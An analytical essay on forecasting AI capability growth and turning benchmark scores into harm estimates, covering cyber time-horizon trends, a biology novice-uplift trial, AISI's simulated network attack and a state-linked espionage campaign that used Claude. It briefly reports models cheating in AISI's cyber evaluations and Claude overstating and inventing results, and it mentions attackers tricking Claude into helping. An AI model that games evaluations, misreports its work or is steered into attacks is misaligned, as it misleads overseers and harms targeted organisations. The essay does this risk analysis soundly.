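AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. It cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, and newer models then exceeded the faster trend. The revision alone changes a one-year projection from 2.8-fold growth to 5.9-fold. Someone who had treated the 8-month trend as a cautious estimate would have prepared for less than half the growth that the revised estimate implied. These projections don't establish what longer task lengths mean for real attacks.

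Experts have tended to move their forecasts earlier, too. Sarma and colleagues report that in two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Neither date has arrived, so the revisions don't show that the earlier forecasts were wrong. The wording of a question can also shift answers by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues add that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, so forecasters have few long records to check their predictions against.

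The speed of AI research has surprised some specialists. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3, so Greenblatt's may have been only slightly too low.

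### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, projected faster-than-exponential growth. Its authors have since graded it and found that real progress has been slower than it projected. In the discussion on tdo's page, one commenter read from its chart an 80 per cent time horizon of four hours for the end of 2025, and took GPT-5's 25 minutes in August as strong evidence against the scenario. Another noted that matching the scenario required a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults, by the end of August, when the best model had about 75.

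The commenters dismissed the four-hour projection slightly too early. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos's 80 per cent time horizon at four hours in early 2026, so the projection was off by only a few months. But the scenario's curve then climbs so steeply that the gap has widened again. According to Naam, by late 2026 the scenario had models completing tasks that take several months, while METR's update puts the best models at about a week, and only at 50 per cent reliability.

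Greenblatt (2025) describes a similar disappointment in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly compelling, and thought such progress might mean a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours, but he still judged progress to be somewhat faster than before. Nine months later, Mythos had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, so a forecaster who concluded in August that rapid growth had been ruled out would have made a worse mistake than Greenblatt did.

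Naam's main criticism is that projections from benchmarks overstate the time horizons of AI agents on real work. OpenAI and Google have published how often AI agents complete research tasks that their own staff give them. From these data, Naam estimates an 80 per cent time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark projections are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap comes from the definition of human time, because an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. If this accounts for a factor of ten, a factor of three or four remains unexplained.

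He also reads near-flat growth from OpenAI's data, but this depends on the chosen reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports these success rates:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the middle of each band gives a 50 per cent time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months. On the same curves, the 80 per cent time horizon barely rose, from 13 minutes to 16. Agents became much better at long tasks, but the curves suggest that they still fail at many short ones. Two points are too few for a reliable curve, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the range of the data, so the near-flat trend needs confirmation from OpenAI's results on shorter tasks.

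The tasks may also have changed. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have given agents different work as models improved. If the new work was harder, the success rates understate the improvement. Naam's claim about the level of capability is better supported. Time horizons are far shorter in real research than on METR's tasks, and a planner who uses METR's hours to measure what an agent can do unaided in an ordinary office will overestimate it.

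### Why the shape of growth matters

Under faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and under slowing growth it takes more. Suppose the next doubling takes 120 days, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time, the same time or 10 per cent more:

| Each doubling takes | Growth after 1 year | Growth after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 6.9-fold | 110-fold |
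| The same time | 8.2-fold | 560-fold |
| 10% less than the last | 11-fold | 9 million-fold |

The choice of curve hardly affects a one-year projection, but it determines a three-year one. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite after 1,200 days. That is impossible for a real quantity, so an analyst who uses this curve for a worst case has to say where it stops applying.

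### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

The most direct evidence is that doubling times have shortened. Greenblatt gave about 210 days as the historical figure, 185 for 2024 and 135 for 2025, and the latest reported value is around 110. Some of the change comes from new tasks, as METR's January revision showed, and these figures come from different versions of the task suite. METR compared several curves for models up to March 2025, before most of the recent acceleration, and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which grows faster than exponentially.

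Forecasters who expect the acceleration to continue usually point to AI doing AI research, since each generation should arrive sooner if better models speed up the work of building their successors. METR spent from August to October 2026 inside Anthropic examining this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. On those figures, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

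Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Naam, however, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

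Data from other developers suggest a smaller acceleration than the near doubling at Anthropic. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon, so these rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months, an acceleration of about a sixth.

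Long tasks may also be less of an obstacle than people expect. Holmes and Schmitt found that the effort a machine needs grows more slowly with difficulty than the effort a person needs for 20 of the 25 model set-ups they could test, contrary to what the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested. GPT-5.4 generated only about 4.4 times as much text for a problem that took people ten times as long. They measured this only on problems that the models solved at least half the time, so it does not show how the effort grows on problems just beyond a model's reach.

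### The case for slowing

Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed. It works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America reports that developers find it harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a direction for research. Longer projects involve more such work, so growth may slow as time horizons reach weeks and months. METR's findings on judgement support this, as does its earlier observation that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people grade the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

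Some of the growth may also be a one-off. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, started with such a small share of compute that developers could scale it up very quickly. If they increased its compute tenfold a year from a hundredth of that used for pre-training, the two would match in two years. After that, post-training could grow only about as fast as total compute, which is limited by power and money.

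Despite these reasons to expect growth to slow, METR's data do not yet show it slowing, which is partly why METR rejects an S-curve for its chart. After its work at Anthropic, METR reported no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months. It also said that it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view of these obstacles several times during the investigation.

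## From a measured capability to an estimate of harm

A planner who learns that a model can do a week's skilled work on METR's tasks still does not know how much damage it could help someone cause. To get from a test score to damage in the world, an analyst has to show that four things hold:

1. The test resembles the real task closely enough for the score to carry over.
2. Someone who wants to cause harm can use the model.
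3. That person can also do whatever the model cannot, such as obtaining materials or handling equipment.
4. Defenders do not adapt in time to stop the attempt.

The probabilities multiply, as in the invented example of attacks on small firms, so one low probability can keep the expected harm small even when the test score is very high.

Analysts often skip the work of getting from a measured capability to an estimate of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls the methods for anticipating misuse immature and finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

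Hostile intent is somewhat easier to observe here than among states, because a developer can see what its users ask for. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also covers biology, and according to WDBO it describes unnamed people who tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. So some users want to cause harm, but Anthropic can count only those it catches, and an attempt may be far from success.

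Most of these people did not have the best models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that only one case in the later report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models. That protection may not last long. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI did not claim that open models would match the more recent jump in ability as quickly.

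### The biology trial

METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This result does not establish that a beginner with o3 can do what a virologist can. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory.

In a study in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

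Four people in the language-model group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from models cutting a beginner's chances by about three quarters to models more than doubling them.

Other results favoured the group with models, which did better on four of the five tasks. The difference was largest in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the internet group. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose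 this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the comparison they had registered in advance.

Models helped far more when the tasks were done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 is only a rough guide to how much laboratory work reduces the benefit. One possible reason for the gap is that watching someone do a delicate job teaches more than reading about it, since both groups in Hong and colleagues' study named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

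In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold effect, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely, rather than five times. The risk would double if, for example, a quarter of it rose fivefold and the rest stayed the same (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2). The forecasters had no record of such outbreaks to check their estimate against.

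### What a null result says about later models

The trial was weak evidence even about the models it used. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. The tasks proved so hard that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Nine people finished the core tasks, four with a model and five without. That result is about 2.4 times as likely if models make no difference as it is if they double the odds of finishing. An analyst who thought those two possibilities equally likely before the trial should now give about 70% to no difference and 30% to doubling. The model group's better progress at intermediate steps partly reverses this modest change.

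How much later models will help depends largely on why people failed. On one task, the models often suggested the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised in biology make fewer such mistakes. Better models could remove that obstacle within months. They may be much less help to someone who cannot keep a sample clean, at least until they can watch and correct a beginner at the bench. People will also get better at using the models. In this group, 40 per cent never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

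Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The trial probably understates what a practised user with newer tools could do. It also tested only beginners, whereas a trained biologist could spot a model's errors. But it left out several obstacles, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

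A planner can conclude from the trial that in mid-2025 the benefit to beginners on a typical task was probably less than 2.6-fold. A single measurement cannot show a trend, so projecting a rise or fall in that benefit would require at least a second trial of the same kind, with newer models.

### A simulated attack on an undefended network

The scores on cyber attacks are more alarming. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker needs 32 steps to go from a first foothold to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

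AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished this network in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent intervals are wide (31 to 83 per cent for the newer Mythos Preview and 11 to 60 per cent for GPT-5.5), so the difference between the two models on this network could be luck. But the newer Mythos Preview also finished a second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

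The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-run company's. Nobody monitors it, it lacks the software that companies use to detect intruders, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The attacker also starts with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The scores also need checking, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

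A simple calculation shows how much the missing defenders could matter. Suppose that a company has some chance of catching the intruder at each of the 32 steps, and that being caught ends the attack:

| Chance of being caught at each step | Success if 30% undefended | Success if 60% undefended |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% |
| 1% | 22% | 43% |
| 5% | 6% | 12% |
| 10% | 1% | 2% |

Nobody has measured the figure in the first column for these models, and a model that had to avoid alarms might learn to set off fewer of them. A low success rate is also less reassuring when each attempt takes little money or effort. At 6 per cent, an attacker who tries 100 such companies should expect to get into about six.

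RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. Tests on real products come closer to the real task. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, worked with OpenAI to try GPT-6 Astra on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used products, but solved none of the hardest challenges and did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

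Defenders can use the same abilities. AISI staff spent two weeks using leading models to search a copy of their research platform for faults. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A model that scores higher therefore makes attacks easier, but it can also help defenders make the target harder to attack. The net effect depends on whether attackers or defenders get the model first and how quickly defenders fix the faults it finds.

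### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a real operation that passed through every step of the chain. Anthropic attributes the operation, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tricked Claude into helping it attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

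The attackers got into only a handful of the targets. Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, so the attackers had to check its claims. Over about ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them.

Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that would let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them. He adds that many people in the security industry thought AI's actual role was unclear. Anthropic had the best view of what Claude did, but outsiders have to trust its figure of 80 to 90 per cent.

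If that estimate is right, and only human effort limited the group, the same people could run five to ten times as many campaigns. The gain was probably smaller, since checking false claims also takes effort. Unlike the biology trial, the campaign had no comparison group. Skilled hackers without AI might have got into as many of the 30 targets, but more slowly.

The campaign shows that a capable group can use a language model for most of an attack on real organisations. It is much weaker evidence for Anthropic's further claim that less experienced groups can now potentially mount such attacks, because this group was well resourced, chose the targets itself and built the system that directed Claude.

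### How cautious assumptions compound

With so little evidence at each step, an analyst may use a pessimistic figure every time to be safe, which makes the final estimate far more pessimistic than any of the individual figures.

Suppose an analyst estimates the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks by multiplying four uncertain factors. Her middle estimates are 20 hostile groups, 10 attacks per group, a 5 per cent success rate and a loss of $2 million per success, which gives $20 million. For each factor, she puts the 95th percentile at five times the middle estimate: 100 groups, 50 attacks, 25 per cent and $10 million. Multiplying those gives $12.5 billion, 625 times as much. She may believe this is also a 95th percentile, with a one in 20 chance of greater damage.

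If the factors are independent, the chance of exceeding the analyst's figure is about one in 2,000. This assumes that each factor is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that all four have the same standard deviation σ on that scale. The 95th percentile of each factor is 1.645σ above its median, so the analyst's figure, which combines four of them, is 6.58σ above the overall median. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √4 × σ, or 2σ, because independent errors partly cancel. That puts the analyst's figure 3.29 standard deviations above the median, at about the 99.95th percentile. The actual 95th percentile is $500 million.

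The answer changes if the factors tend to be high or low together:

| Relation between the factors | Percentile of the $12.5 billion | True 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.95th | $500 million |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 98th | $3.2 billion |
| All move together | 95th | $12.5 billion |

Some of these factors are probably correlated. A model that is easier to use could attract more groups, let each group attack more often and raise their success rate. News of many attacks could also lead companies to repair their systems, which would lower the success rate. An analyst who assumes the factors are independent without checking for such links can set the worst case much too low.

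Using the middle estimate at every step causes the opposite error, an underestimate of expected loss. The result is the median loss, $20 million, but a planner who compares costs with expected loss needs the average. Rare high values raise each factor's average to about 1.6 times its median, so the average of the product is about $136 million if the factors are independent. The best way to avoid both errors is to keep the whole range for each factor, combine the ranges, and choose a percentile only at the end.

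### Classifying a model as dangerous before proof

Developers have to decide on safeguards before anyone can complete an estimate of harm. OpenAI bases this decision on capability levels. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, and "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

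When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time and called this a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it classified the model as Critical. Irregular's tests alone would not have been enough to decide the classification, because Astra found serious flaws in real products but did not defeat fully hardened targets.

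The main argument for classifying early is that proof takes too long. Hong and colleagues began their trial in June 2025 and published it the following February, and developers had released stronger models before the eight-week trial ended. Test scores can also underestimate a model's ability. AISI allowed each attempt on its network a large but fixed amount of computation and expects that models would do better with more. An unnecessary safeguard is also easier to reverse than a release, since a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

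However, restrictions also keep a model from people who would use it to repair their systems, as AISI's staff did. "We cannot rule it out" is also a very easy standard to meet. As models reach the top of the available tests, developers will be able to say it of nearly every new model, so the label will no longer separate the dangerous ones from the rest. A developer may even gain from a frightening label, because it advertises a powerful product.

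Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, they argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and did not cause a catastrophe when it launched. The lack of a catastrophe is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but only weak evidence against a smaller risk. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 10 per cent, a launch would probably pass without one.

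Early classification is easiest to justify when the safeguard imposes little burden and defenders can still get access, because even a small probability of serious harm then makes the safeguard worthwhile. A long halt in development is a greater burden and needs better evidence. In either case, "Critical" describes what a model may be able to do. A planner who treats it as a probability of harm has skipped the other steps in the estimate. Developers could make that mistake less likely by stating whether a model reached the threshold in tests or the tests merely failed to rule that out. They could also name a result that would lower the classification, such as repeated failure on a network with active defenders.
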